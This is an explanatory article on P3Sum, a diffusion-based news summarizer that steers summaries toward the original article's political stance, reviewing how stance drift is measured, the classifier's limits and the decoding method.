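# P3Sum: keeping an author's political perspective in machine-written news summaries

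## What a news summary should keep of its author's view

P3Sum is a computer program that summarizes news articles and tries to give each summary the same political leaning as its article, whether that article is a conservative column or an even-handed report. The three Ps stand for "preserve", "political" and "perspectives". Yuhan Liu of Xi'an Jiaotong University and Shangbin Feng of the University of Washington contributed equally. Their co-authors were Xiaochuang Han, Vidhisha Balachandran, Chan Young Park, Sachin Kumar and Yulia Tsvetkov.

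Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) presented *P³Sum* in Mexico City in June 2024, at the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They had posted a first version online in November 2023 under a different title, *What Constitutes a Faithful Summary?*, which describes their argument better than the acronym does. They use politics as a case study, but their larger aim is a summary that is true to what an author meant as well as to what the author reported.

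Liu and colleagues claim that existing summarizers, including large language models, change the political stance of a news article in more than half of their summaries. A classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) labels the stance as left, center or right on a United States scale. They also claim that steering a summary towards the article's stance while the summarizer is writing it makes such changes less common.

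### Faithful to the facts

The earliest summarizers copied the most important passages of an article. Later ones wrote their own sentences. Developers trained them on large collections of articles, each paired with a reference summary that served as the model answer. A user can now ask a large language model for a summary without first training it for the task. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) report in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* that in large comparisons people rated such summaries about as highly as human-written ones, and overwhelmingly preferred them to the reference summaries in the older training sets.

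Most research on summary quality has examined whether summaries are factually faithful, meaning that the article supports every statement in the summary. One of several automatic checks estimates whether each sentence of the summary follows from the article. Another generates questions from the article and tests whether the summary leads to the right answers. Both checks compare the summary only with the article, so a summary that repeats the article's mistakes still counts as faithful.

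A summary can pass such a check and still change the stance. Take an invented article from a left-leaning newspaper. The council of a town called Riverton has voted five to four to cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent. Most of the article is about tenants. Rents have risen 31 percent in four years, and rising rents have made one family move three times. Near the end, the article mentions that a developer has shelved 200 apartments because of the cap. Here are three possible summaries:

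- Riverton has capped rent increases at 3 percent. Rents there rose 31 percent in four years, and one family had to move three times.
- Riverton has capped rent increases by a single vote. A developer has already shelved 200 apartments because of the cap.
- Riverton's council voted five to four to cap yearly rent increases at 3 percent.

Every statement in all three summaries is in the article. The first summary keeps the article's sympathy for tenants, while the second uses a detail the author put near the end to argue against the cap. The third also changes the article's stance, because it takes no side and the article did.

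An author's view shows in the selection of facts and also in word choice. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, call the first informational bias and the second lexical bias, and give examples of both from real headlines. When the Trump administration held back military aid to Ukraine, a left-leaning outlet reported that Trump had ordered the hold days before calling Ukraine's president. A right-leaning outlet put the administration's "corruption concerns" in the headline. After a fatal shooting in Portland, one headline used "suspect" and "protester", and another used "gunman" and "victim". A summarizer can undo such a choice by replacing a noun with a milder one. Liscio and colleagues describe an article that quotes campaign groups' harsh words about a US climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" would summarize that passage accurately but lose the condemnation.

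Liu and colleagues tested T5, an older summarizer, on an article about Joe Biden's election victory. The article mostly analyzed who had voted for whom, and the classifier labeled it center. T5 reduced it to a list of the obstacles Biden would face: a Republican Senate, a conservative Supreme Court and hostile Trump supporters. The classifier labeled that summary left. Liu and colleagues also fault T5 for a factual error, because the Democrats went on to win the Senate. But the phrase about a Republican Senate is in the article, so T5 was faithful by the usual definition, even though it got the emphasis wrong.

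### Why a summarizer might lean, and whether readers would be moved

Much of the background comes from two other papers by Tsvetkov, Feng and colleagues. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) traces political bias from training text into models, and from models into the tasks people use them for. The researchers gave 14 language models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores a respondent on an economic and a social axis. The models landed in all four quadrants. The researchers then trained two of them further on left-leaning, center and right-leaning news and Reddit posts, after filtering out text that looked hateful. Left- and right-leaning text generally moved a model in the matching direction, mostly by small amounts.

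Finally, Feng and colleagues built detectors for hate speech and misinformation on top of the partisan models. Left-leaning detectors were better at catching hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media. Right-leaning ones tended to do better on hate speech against men and white people, and were stricter with left-leaning media. The gaps were often only a point or two. The same kind of model can write summaries, so its lean may also affect what it keeps from an article, but they did not test this. They warn that filtering opinions out of the training data risks censorship and exclusion, and prefer to combine several models with different leanings. This worked better than the best single model, with a balanced accuracy of 90.9 percent against 88.6 on misinformation.

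In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the separate question of whether slanted machine text influences people. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. None of them knew that the chatbot might be biased. In one task, participants gave their opinion on obscure topics such as covenant marriage before and after talking to the chatbot. In the other, they played a mayor and divided money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, with the chatbot as adviser.

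Participants shifted their budgets towards the chatbot's bias, even when that bias ran against their own party. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Opinions shifted less uniformly. For example, the liberal chatbot did not raise support for liberal topics more than the neutral one did.

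The biased and neutral chatbots did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but they did emphasize different aspects of the budget, such as security or fairness. A summarizer also controls emphasis. However, the experiment tested conversations with a single model (GPT-3.5) explicitly instructed to take sides, and it measured only the immediate effect. A two-sentence summary with a slight lean may well have less effect.

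### Neutral, separate or preserved

If summaries can be slanted and can sway readers, the obvious remedy is to remove the slant, which is what Lee and colleagues aim to do. They argue that biased framing deepens polarization, and that sites that place left- and right-leaning articles side by side leave readers to work out what the two have in common. Staff at AllSides, one such site, write neutral roundups by hand, which is slow. So Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 sets of three articles on the same event, one each from the left, center and right, together with the AllSides roundup, and trained a model to write the roundup.

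Arguments for neutrality also apply outside news. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, which Feng, Park and Tsvetkov also co-wrote, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. They nonetheless hold that full neutrality is impossible, because even the middle of the political spectrum is a position, and they would accept approximations instead. Lee and colleagues similarly concede that "center" articles in their own data can still carry framing bias.

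Balanced input doesn't guarantee balanced output either. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-, center- and right-leaning articles, then labeled the summaries they wrote. The smaller Qwen2.5 models wrote left-leaning summaries 44 to 54 percent of the time, while roughly half of the Llama 3 models' summaries leaned right. The paper compared these results with an even three-way split, which is a strange target if each summary is supposed to be neutral, but it is hard to attribute the two model families' opposite leanings to the articles.

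A more basic difficulty is that P3Sum has only one article to work from, while Lee and colleagues' model has three to compare. A program can soften the wording of a single article, but it cannot restore what the author left out without adding material from elsewhere. If the Riverton article had never mentioned the shelved apartments, no summary of it could have been balanced.

Another option is to give each side its own summary. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, start from evidence that people misunderstand their political opponents and that encountering other views can reduce polarization. They use passages from The Flip Side, a publication that collects left- and right-leaning commentary on one issue at a time. A model receives about ten passages in mixed order, so it must work out which side each belongs to before writing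 one sentence on what the left thinks and another on what the right thinks.

Deas and McKeown tested 11 models and found that all of them had trouble staying faithful to the intended side. On one automatic measure of how well the source passages supported the summaries, the best scores out of 100 were 42 for the left summaries and 54 for the right. However, political science students rated GPT-4o's summaries 3.2 for how accurately they conveyed each side's attitude, compared with 2.9 for the publication's own. The automatic measures of attitude had almost no correlation with the students' ratings, so the ratings are probably the better guide for this task. Separate summaries are a worthwhile goal because they show the reader that there is a dispute and what each side says in it. But they need commentary from both sides, and they sort opinion into exactly two camps.

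P3Sum aims to preserve the author's political perspective. Readers take a summary as an account of what the article says, so a summary that changes the article's stance misrepresents the writer and may misinform the reader, even if its facts are accurate. Liscio and colleagues similarly argue that journalists choose morally charged words deliberately, so a summary should preserve them.

Liu and colleagues considered neutral summaries but rejected them as the only goal. They write that a good system should keep the author's perspective "for opinion diversity and democratic discourse". They seem to worry that a few programs may come to summarize everybody's news, and that if all of them move articles towards the same middle, a reader who follows three newspapers will get the same perspective from each. There is some evidence of such a shift. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left,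 Right, or Center?*, found a systematic tendency towards centrist framing across nine recent language models. Opinion is divided on whether that is a fault. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, consider a move towards neutral an improvement. Fisher, Appel and colleagues describe an idea close to Liu and colleagues' reasoning, which they call neutrality through diversity. Individual sources may lean, and balance comes from the range of them. They apply this idea to AI systems but take it from the press.

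One objection to preserving an author's view is that it passes partisan slant on to readers in a shorter form that more people will read. One reply is that the slant belongs to the article, where readers would have met it anyway. This seems right as long as readers know whose view it is. The reply is weaker when the summary appears in a chat window without the newspaper's name, since people tend to see language models as objective. A label giving the outlet and its leaning would help identify the source, but it is less clear how much it would protect readers. In Fisher, Feng and colleagues' experiment, 54 percent of the people with a biased chatbot recognized the bias. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot influenced these people less than those who didn't, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

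## Measuring whether a summary changes an article's stance

Liu and colleagues test whether a summary keeps its article's stance by using their stance classifier to label the article and the summary separately. If the labels match, the summary counts as having kept the stance. Articles in POLITICS, one of their datasets, which contains political news, already have labels, so the classifier only has to label the summary.

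Two scores condense these comparisons. Write f(d) for the article's label and f(s) for the summary's, code left, center and right as -1, 0 and 1, and let N be the number of articles:

Success rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(d) = f(s)]

Stance distance = (1/N) × Σ |f(d) − f(s)|

The term 1[...] equals 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. A perfect classifier would label the three summaries of the left-leaning Riverton article left, right and center. One label matches the article's, so the success rate is 33 percent. The distances are 0, 2 and 1, which average to 1.

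The distances in the paper's main results don't fit this formula. On one dataset, for example, T5 has a success rate of 47 percent and a stance distance of 0.38. But if 53 percent of the labels changed, and each change adds at least 1 to the sum, the distance must be at least 0.53. Another table lists P3Sum's distances at twice the size, so all the distances in the main table are apparently half what the formula gives.

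### How the classifier learned left from right

Both scores depend entirely on the classifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), a different team at the University of Michigan, describe it in *POLITICS*. They continued training RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on US political news. They collected 3.7 million articles published by 11 outlets between 2000 and 2021 and labeled each with its outlet's political leaning. The left outlets included CNN, the New York Times and Daily Kos. The center outlets were USA Today, the Associated Press and The Hill, and the right outlets were Fox News, the Washington Times and Breitbart.

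An algorithm then grouped articles about the same story. When Donald Trump tested positive for Covid, for example, Daily Kos accused him of lying about when he got the result, while the Washington Times and Breitbart quoted him saying he was doing well. RoBERTa turns each article into a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Training pulls the Washington Times and Breitbart points together and pushes the Daily Kos point away. In symbols, if a is one article, p an article on the same story from the same side, and n one from the opposite side, each such triplet adds this to the error that training tries to reduce:

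max(0, ‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + δ)

The error falls to zero once the article from the opposing side is farther away than the one from the same side by a margin δ. All three articles cover the same event, so the model can't infer their side from their topic and has to use differences in wording and in the choice of facts. A second objective pushes apart articles from the same outlet that cover different stories, which discourages the model from simply recognizing an outlet by its stock phrases. The left-right comparison excludes center articles, so the model learns about the center mainly from labeled examples at a later stage.

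After that later stage, the classifier scored a macro F1 of 74.9 out of 100 on articles from AllSides. For the label "left", F1 combines the share of texts labeled left that really are left with the share of left texts that the classifier finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels. Plain RoBERTa scored 74.8, so the special training made almost no difference on these articles. It raised scores by about ten points on hyperpartisan news and on the collected comments of YouTube users. In general, it helped most with long and formal texts.

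Summaries are usually formal but short. P3Sum's are limited to 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the AllSides articles run to several hundred words. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier only on the kind of text they had fine-tuned it on, and they write that how well it works on other genres needs further evaluation.

Articles are labeled by outlet, so a plain report of a Senate vote counts as left if the New York Times printed it. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting traces of the outlet. A summary removes many of those traces, so the classifier may label it differently from the article even if the summary keeps the author's view.

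### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the POLITICS dataset and from CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They had six models summarize them: four older ones (T5, BART, PEGASUS and BRIO) and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The results, in percent of summaries, were:

| Model | Same label | Moved one step | Flipped between left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
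| PEGASUS | 45.0 | 33.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 44.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 41.2 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| BART | 40.6 | 33.2 | 26.2 |
| BRIO | 39.0 | 23.6 | 37.4 |
| T5 | 38.4 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

In the paper, ChatGPT's figures add up to 103.8 percent and BART's to 96.2 percent. Swapping the two models' figures for flips from right to left brings both totals to 100, and the table above includes that correction. The paper says that around 25 percent of summaries drift to the partisan extremes, but in its detailed figures, full flips range from 22 to 37 percent across the six models and exceed 30 percent for four of them.

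Five of the six models moved more summaries to the right than to the left. This is weak evidence of a right-wing bias, because a summary of a left-labeled article can only stay left or move right. If the sample contained many such articles, even random labels would have shifted to the right overall.

Center articles are a better test because their summaries can drift either way. Liu and colleagues compared how often each model's summaries of center articles from the POLITICS dataset were right-leaning and left-leaning. Summarizers such as BRIO drifted right, while most of the large language models drifted left. The same classifier labeled all of these summaries, so a political lean in the classifier would have pushed every model's results in the same direction. The opposite drifts are therefore probably not just classifier error, though the classifier may be reacting to differences in writing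 style.

The reference summaries did no better than the models at preserving stance. Their stance label differed from the article's in 57 percent of cases on CNN/DM and 61 percent on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Developers use these references both to train and to evaluate summarizers, so Liu and colleagues worry that the references pass their bias on.

The P3Sum paper tested whether a reference summary influences the stance of ChatGPT's own summary by showing ChatGPT an article with its reference summary, then asking it to summarize the same article. When the reference had moved to the right, ChatGPT's summary was more likely to move right too, and the pattern for the left was similar. ChatGPT may well have imitated the reference. But the pattern could also arise without imitation, because both summaries are compared with the same article. If the classifier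 wrongly labels a center article left, then a faithful reference and a faithful ChatGPT summary will both seem to have moved right. Comparing these summaries with ones that ChatGPT wrote without seeing the reference would help separate the two explanations.

### How much of this could be classifier error

Even a summary that keeps its article's stance perfectly can fail the test, because the classifier may mislabel either text. Suppose that it labels any text correctly with probability a, that its errors on the article and the summary are independent, and that it chooses each of the two wrong labels equally often. The labels of a perfect summary and its article then match if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way:

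P(match) = a² + (1 − a)²/2

The macro F1 of 74.9 is a rough basis for setting a = 0.75, since F1 isn't quite the same as accuracy and AllSides rates articles on a five-point scale. The result is 0.5625 + 0.03125, or 59 percent, so a perfect summarizer would seem to change the stance of 41 percent of articles. If a summary's label were unrelated to its article's, and the three labels were equally common, a third of the pairs would match by chance. The audited models scored 38 to 45 percent, which is closer to chance than to the 59 percent for a perfect summarizer.

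On these assumptions, classifier error explains much of the audit's result but not all of it. With balanced labels, error alone would produce full flips in about 14 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 37 percent in the audit. Correcting the success rates for classifier error, including errors that hide real changes in stance, gives an estimate that the six models changed the stance in about 37 to 54 percent of cases, rather than the measured 55 to 62 percent.

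The assumption that errors split evenly between the wrong labels has little effect, since a perfect summarizer would still score only 62.5 percent if every error went to the same wrong label. The assumption that errors are independent matters more. A summary repeats words from its article, so the classifier may mislabel both in the same way. Such shared errors would raise a perfect summarizer's score above 59 percent, making the models' scores look worse by comparison.

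Assuming that the classifier is equally accurate on articles and summaries may understate how well the models did. If it is right on 75 percent of articles but only 60 percent of summaries, a perfect summarizer would score 50 percent. If it is right on only half of the summaries, a perfect summarizer would score 44 percent, about what the best audited model scored. Liu and colleagues had people check P3Sum's summaries but not those of the six audited models, so the classifier's accuracy on the audited summaries is unknown.

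The XSUM references suggest that the classifier's accuracy can be low. Each reference is the sentence that introduces an article on the BBC's website, usually written by the article's author. For 37.8 percent of the references, the classifier labeled the article left-leaning and the reference right-leaning, and for only 5.0 percent it did the reverse. BBC journalists are unlikely to open more than a third of their articles with a sentence from the opposite side of American politics.

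Classifier error is a much more plausible explanation. A single sentence contains few clues, and the classifier was trained on American outlets. XSUM also includes sport and weather, and the classifier has no label for non-political texts. Liu and colleagues note that CNN/DM has non-political articles too. On CNN/DM, whose references are several sentences long, full flips from right to left (20.6 percent) were more common than full flips from left to right (7.4 percent). This reversal seems more likely to come from the classifier than from how journalists write.

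### Newer measurements show movement to the center

In January 2026, Kennedy and colleagues reported a similar test of nine newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model wrote faithful summaries, about 100 tokens long, of 1,000 articles with AllSides labels. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then labeled the summaries. About 38 to 44 percent of its labels matched the article's, almost the same range as in the 2023 audit.

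However, Gemini also did poorly on the original articles. On 12,000 of them, its macro F1 was only 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, implies that it gave the expected label about 47 percent of the time. A "summary" that repeated the whole article would thus have scored about 47 percent, and the nine models scored only about 3 to 9 points lower. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from disagreement between Gemini and the AllSides labels, not from summarizing.

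Gemini was much better at recognizing deliberate slant. When Kennedy and colleagues asked for left-leaning summaries, it labeled 95 percent of Grok 4's and 89 percent of GPT-5's as left. When they asked for right-leaning ones, it labeled 83 percent of Grok 4's as right but only about 60 percent of GPT-5's. It labeled most of the rest as center and few as the opposite of the requested side, a pattern Kennedy and colleagues call center-collapse. Gemini also overused the center label on the original articles, so its labeling probably explains some of the collapse.

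Outlet names can mislead such judges too. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) asked six language models to label the same articles under different outlet names. The labels shifted towards the leaning of the named outlet, and even invented names, such as the Millennial Times, affected them. Articles without a strong slant were the most affected. News articles often mention their outlet, so if a summary leaves the name out, a judge may label the two texts differently for that reason alone.

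Xia and colleagues ran by far the largest of these tests, on products that people actually use. In February and March 2026 they opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US outlets in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, and had each browser's built-in AI summarize them. GPT-5.2 rated the articles and the 41,331 summaries on a five-point scale from far left to far right, with the midpoint meaning no bias. The summaries toned down 28 percent of the left-leaning articles and 33 percent of the right-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles, 95 percent got neutral summaries. The share of summaries that kept the article's stance could therefore be as high as 85 percent overall, but no higher than about 69 percent for articles that leaned to one side.

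The results varied by browser. Edge toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. GPT-5.2 also rated each text's attitude toward Republicans and Democrats. Averaged over the browsers, summaries toned down 41 percent of the articles that favored Republicans but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35 and 33 percent.

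After reading a small sample, Xia and colleagues suggest that part of the asymmetry comes from the articles. Praise often rests on tone and selective quotation, which a summary easily drops, while criticism is often the substance of the article. This wouldn't explain why Edge stood out. Edge usually introduces its output as a "clear, concise summary", but it sometimes replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did so in 6.6 percent of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

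The check on GPT-5.2 was small. Its ratings matched a human annotator's for 80 percent of 25 articles and 75 summaries, but its macro F1 was only 0.47. Most disagreements were between neighboring points on the scale. GPT-5.2 rated about two thirds of all the texts neutral, so rating every text neutral might also have produced fairly high agreement. Errors could also exaggerate how much the summaries tone down an article's stance, because when GPT-5.2 wrongly rates a neutral article as slanted, it will often still rate the summary correctly. The stability of the neutral articles is reassuring, since very erratic ratings would have shifted more than 5 percent of them away from neutral.

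Other researchers have avoided labeling summaries as left, center or right. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) asked four models for three summaries of each article: an ordinary one, a pro-Democratic one and a pro-Republican one. They then trained one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the pro-Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones. Lower accuracy means the two sets are more alike. Across 20,344 articles on five contested issues, the ordinary summaries tended to be closer to the pro-Democratic ones. The gap in classifier accuracy was largest on gun control, at up to 9.5 percentage points. But this method doesn't account for the articles' own stance, so faithful summaries would produce the same result if most of the articles leaned left.

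*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) began with 1,018 reports from center outlets, which reduces that problem. It compared each model's neutral summary with left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event, and found that models differed in how closely their summaries resembled each side's coverage. This similarity also depends on how much of the event a summary covers, so it is a rough guide to stance.

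The 2023 audit found many flips between left and right, while the 2026 studies of single articles found movement to the center. This difference may reflect a real change in summarizers, since the newer models write more cautiously than T5 or BRIO, but the models used to judge slant also changed. The POLITICS classifier learned mainly by contrasting left with right, while Gemini 3 Pro tends to label mildly slanted text as center. The meaning of "center" changed too. In the POLITICS classifier's training data, it meant that the article came from one of three outlets. On Xia and colleagues' scale, it meant that the text showed no bias, and most of their articles started there.

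*When Bigger Isn't Better* shows how much the result can depend on the model and the labeling tool. It used a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, to label summaries of several articles at once. The classifier labeled only 4 to 22 percent of each of the 13 models' output as center, and two of the Gemma 3 models leaned right more than 60 percent of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, which Kennedy and colleagues also tested, the center share was only 7 percent. Kennedy and colleagues, with Gemini as the judge, had instead found a pull towards the center across their models. Summarizing several articles is a different task, which may explain part of the contrast. Using the same judge to label the 2023 and 2026 summaries would show how much the summarizers themselves have changed.

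## How P3Sum steers a summary towards the article's stance

P3Sum writes a summary in a fixed number of steps. At each step, it runs the stance classifier on the current draft and nudges the draft towards the article's stance, though the finished summary may still get a different label. Liu and colleagues chose a diffusion language model because this kind of steering needs a full draft to classify before the summary is finished.

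### Why a diffusion model

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. While the model is writing, a classifier can judge only the summary's opening, which may not reveal its stance. "Riverton has capped rent increases" could be followed by the family that moved three times or by the 200 shelved apartments. By the time the stance is clear, the model can no longer change the words that produced it.

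A diffusion model starts with random noise across the whole summary and turns it into text over many steps, revising every word at each step. The classifier therefore always has a full draft to assess, although the early drafts are barely coherent. *SSD-LM* (Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov, 2022) includes an example of an early draft that consists mostly of the word "the".

Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov later co-wrote the P3Sum paper, and most of its method comes from SSD-LM. Diffusion already worked well for images, but text is harder because a program can't make the word "gunman" slightly more like "suspect" the way it can make a pixel slightly redder. SSD-LM solves this by turning each token into a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, and adding noise to the scores. An existing text classifier can take these scores as input without retraining if it splits text into the same tokens.

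To test the steering, Han and colleagues had SSD-LM continue 15 short prompts in a positive or negative tone, guided by a classifier trained on tweets. They then scored the results with a separate classifier trained on Yelp reviews. For continuations of 50 tokens, the guiding classifier detected the intended tone in 99 percent of cases and the Yelp classifier in 94 percent. For 12 tokens, the figures were 90.5 and 79.3 percent. Classifiers trained on different texts will always disagree somewhat, but part of the gap may come from wording that only the guiding classifier labeled with the intended tone.

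SSD-LM writes in blocks, 25 tokens long in most of its tests, and can't revise a block once it has moved on. *TESS* (Karimi Mahabadi, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) removes the blocks and generates the whole output at once. It also uses self-conditioning, which feeds the model's previous draft into the next step. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, TESS came close to BART, a model that writes word by word. TESS scored 39.7 and BART 40.1 on one version of ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. P3Sum combines TESS's whole-text generation with SSD-LM's guidance and uses a stance classifier as the guide.

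| | SSD-LM | TESS | P3Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates at once | A block, usually 25 tokens | The whole output | The whole summary, up to 120 tokens |
| Self-conditioning | None | Averages probabilities | Averages logits |
| Decoding steps | 1,000 to 5,000 | Usually 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guidance strength (λ) | Up to 2,000 | No guidance | 4,000 |

### Training the summarizer

The scores in these lists are called logits. In a clean text, the token at each position has a logit of +K and every other token in the vocabulary has −K. P3Sum sets K to 5, so if the vocabulary had only three tokens, the second would be written (−5, +5, −5). The real vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a 120-token summary is a table of about six million numbers.

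Training adds noise to this table. If S₀ is the clean version and t is the step, the noisy version is:

S_t = √ᾱ_t × S₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of K, and ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as t rises from 0 to its maximum. SSD-LM and TESS lower ᾱ_t along a cosine curve, and P3Sum presumably does the same. On that curve, the original logits keep 99 percent of their size when t is a tenth of its maximum, 71 percent at half and 16 percent at nine tenths.

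The model that learns to undo the noise is RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. It receives an article and a noisy version of its reference summary, together with the step number, and predicts the original summary. Training reduces this error, averaged over random steps and examples:

Loss = −Σ log p(wᵢ | S_t, t)

The sum covers only the summary's tokens wᵢ, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the article. In half of the cases, the model makes a first prediction, averages it with the noisy input and predicts again, which prepares it for self-conditioning. Liu and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps.

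The training loss doesn't reward keeping the article's stance. The model learns to imitate reference summaries, and the stance classifier gave most of those in CNN/DM and XSUM a different label from their articles. Guidance has to counteract this tendency while P3Sum generates the summary. Because guidance is separate from training, a better classifier could replace the current one with no need to retrain the summarizer.

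RoBERTa also limits how much of an article P3Sum can use, because the article and summary together must fit within 512 tokens. With 120 set aside for the summary, about 390 remain for the article, or roughly 300 words. Liu and colleagues don't describe a way around this, so P3Sum probably doesn't process the end of a long article and might miss the shelved apartments in the Riverton story.

### One decoding step

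To write a summary, P3Sum fills the table with pure noise and counts down from step 1,000 to 0. Each step consists of four operations:

1. Estimate: E_t = model((S_{t+1} + E_{t+1}) / 2, t + 1)
2. Guide: G_t = E_t + λ × ∇f(y | softmax(E_t))
3. Project: P_t = +K for one token drawn from G_t at each position, −K for all others
4. Add noise: S_t = √ᾱ_t × P_t + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

The estimate is the model's prediction of the finished summary. The model takes as input the average of the current noisy table and the previous estimate, a technique called self-conditioning that P3Sum takes from TESS.

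P3Sum first applies softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The classifier f uses these probabilities to score how well the draft fits the target stance y, which is left, center or right. The gradient ∇f measures how the score would respond to a small change in each logit. P3Sum multiplies this gradient by λ and adds the result to the logits, which nudges the draft towards the target. The summarizer and classifier themselves don't change.

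Projection picks one token at each position. P3Sum uses top-p sampling with p set to 0.95, so it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 percent and draws one of them at random. It then adds fresh noise, which allows the next step to pick a different token. The noise shrinks as the countdown proceeds, so later choices are less likely to change.

Suppose that an article leans left and that the candidates for one position in its summary are "landlords", "tenants" and "council", the only three words in the vocabulary. This example and all its numbers are made up.

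| | landlords | tenants | council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated logits | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability before guidance | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Change from guidance | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Guided logits | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Probability after guidance | 34% | 56% | 10% |

Guidance has made "tenants" the most likely word. "Landlords" and "tenants" together have only 90 percent of the probability, so top-p sampling keeps all three words, and "landlords" still has a one-in-three chance. If P3Sum draws "tenants", projection gives (−5, +5, −5). When ᾱ_t is 0.64, which on the cosine curve is about 410 steps from the end, P3Sum multiplies these values by 0.8 and adds noise multiplied by 0.6. With noise of (4, −2, 1), the result is (−1.6, 2.8, −3.4).

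The next step averages these numbers with the model's estimate from before guidance, (2.0, 1.8, 0.5). This gives (0.2, 2.3, −1.45), or 87 percent for "tenants". Half of the average at each step is therefore the model's own unsteered draft. The model also receives the article and all the other positions, and it may well switch back to "landlords" before the classifier steers it again.

A change of 0.4 with λ at 4,000 means that the gradient was only 0.0001. Gradients are usually this small because a single logit among six million has little effect on the stance of a whole summary. The gradient is even smaller when the summarizer gives a word a probability near 0 or 1, since a slight change in the logit then barely changes the probability. Guidance therefore has the most influence where several words have a substantial probability. This should help keep the summary close to what the summarizer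 would have written without guidance, as long as λ isn't too large.

### How the settings can go wrong

Liu and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and found that P3Sum preserved stance best at 4,000. At higher values, the text degenerated and control over the stance weakened, which they think may be related to the top-p setting. Han and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in SSD-LM, where a larger λ produced the intended tone more often but made the text less natural, as measured by another language model.

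Liu and colleagues also tested between 1,000 and 8,000 steps, and performance fell steadily as the number rose. They don't explain the decline, but one possible cause is that λ stayed the same, so 8,000 steps steered the summary eight times as often as 1,000. Since 1,000 was the lowest number they tried, the best setting may be lower. TESS, which has no guidance, scored 39.6 on CNN/DailyMail with 100 steps, almost the same as with 1,000, and dropped to 35.6 with 10. If guided summaries behaved similarly, P3Sum could run about ten times faster with 100 steps, though λ would probably need adjusting to make up for the less frequent steering.

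P3Sum is slow. To write one summary, it runs its summarizer 1,000 times, and each time it also runs the classifier forwards and backwards to get the gradient. A word-by-word model needs at most 120 passes for a summary of the same length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but give no timings. SSD-LM, a larger model, took 25 seconds to produce 25 tokens in 1,000 steps. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that even with only 100 steps, TESS was slower than BART for texts under 1,000 tokens, which includes any ordinary news summary.

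The summarizer and the classifier must also have the same vocabulary in the same order. If token 812 is "tenants" in one and "tax" in the other, the gradient will adjust the wrong word's score. P3Sum avoids this problem because its summarizer and the POLITICS classifier both derive from RoBERTa-base. Liu and colleagues write that any off-the-shelf stance classifier could replace POLITICS, but they add in a footnote that it must share the summarizer's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Many newer classifiers use a different tokenizer.

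Guidance also needs the right target, which Liu and colleagues describe as the article's original stance without stating how P3Sum obtains it. P3Sum could use the outlet-based labels in the POLITICS dataset. CNN/DM and XSUM have no such labels, so the classifier presumably labels those articles before it steers their summaries. Either kind of label can be wrong. If a left-leaning article is labeled "center", P3Sum will push a faithful summary away from the author's view over 1,000 steps, leaving it less faithful than it would have been without guidance.

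### Slanting a summary on purpose

The formula works for any target. If someone set y to "right" for every article, the program would push every summary to the right, and the results would still look like ordinary summaries. Liu and colleagues warn that malicious users could steer summaries to the partisan extremes and deepen polarization. They planned to require permission to access the trained weights so that only researchers could use them.

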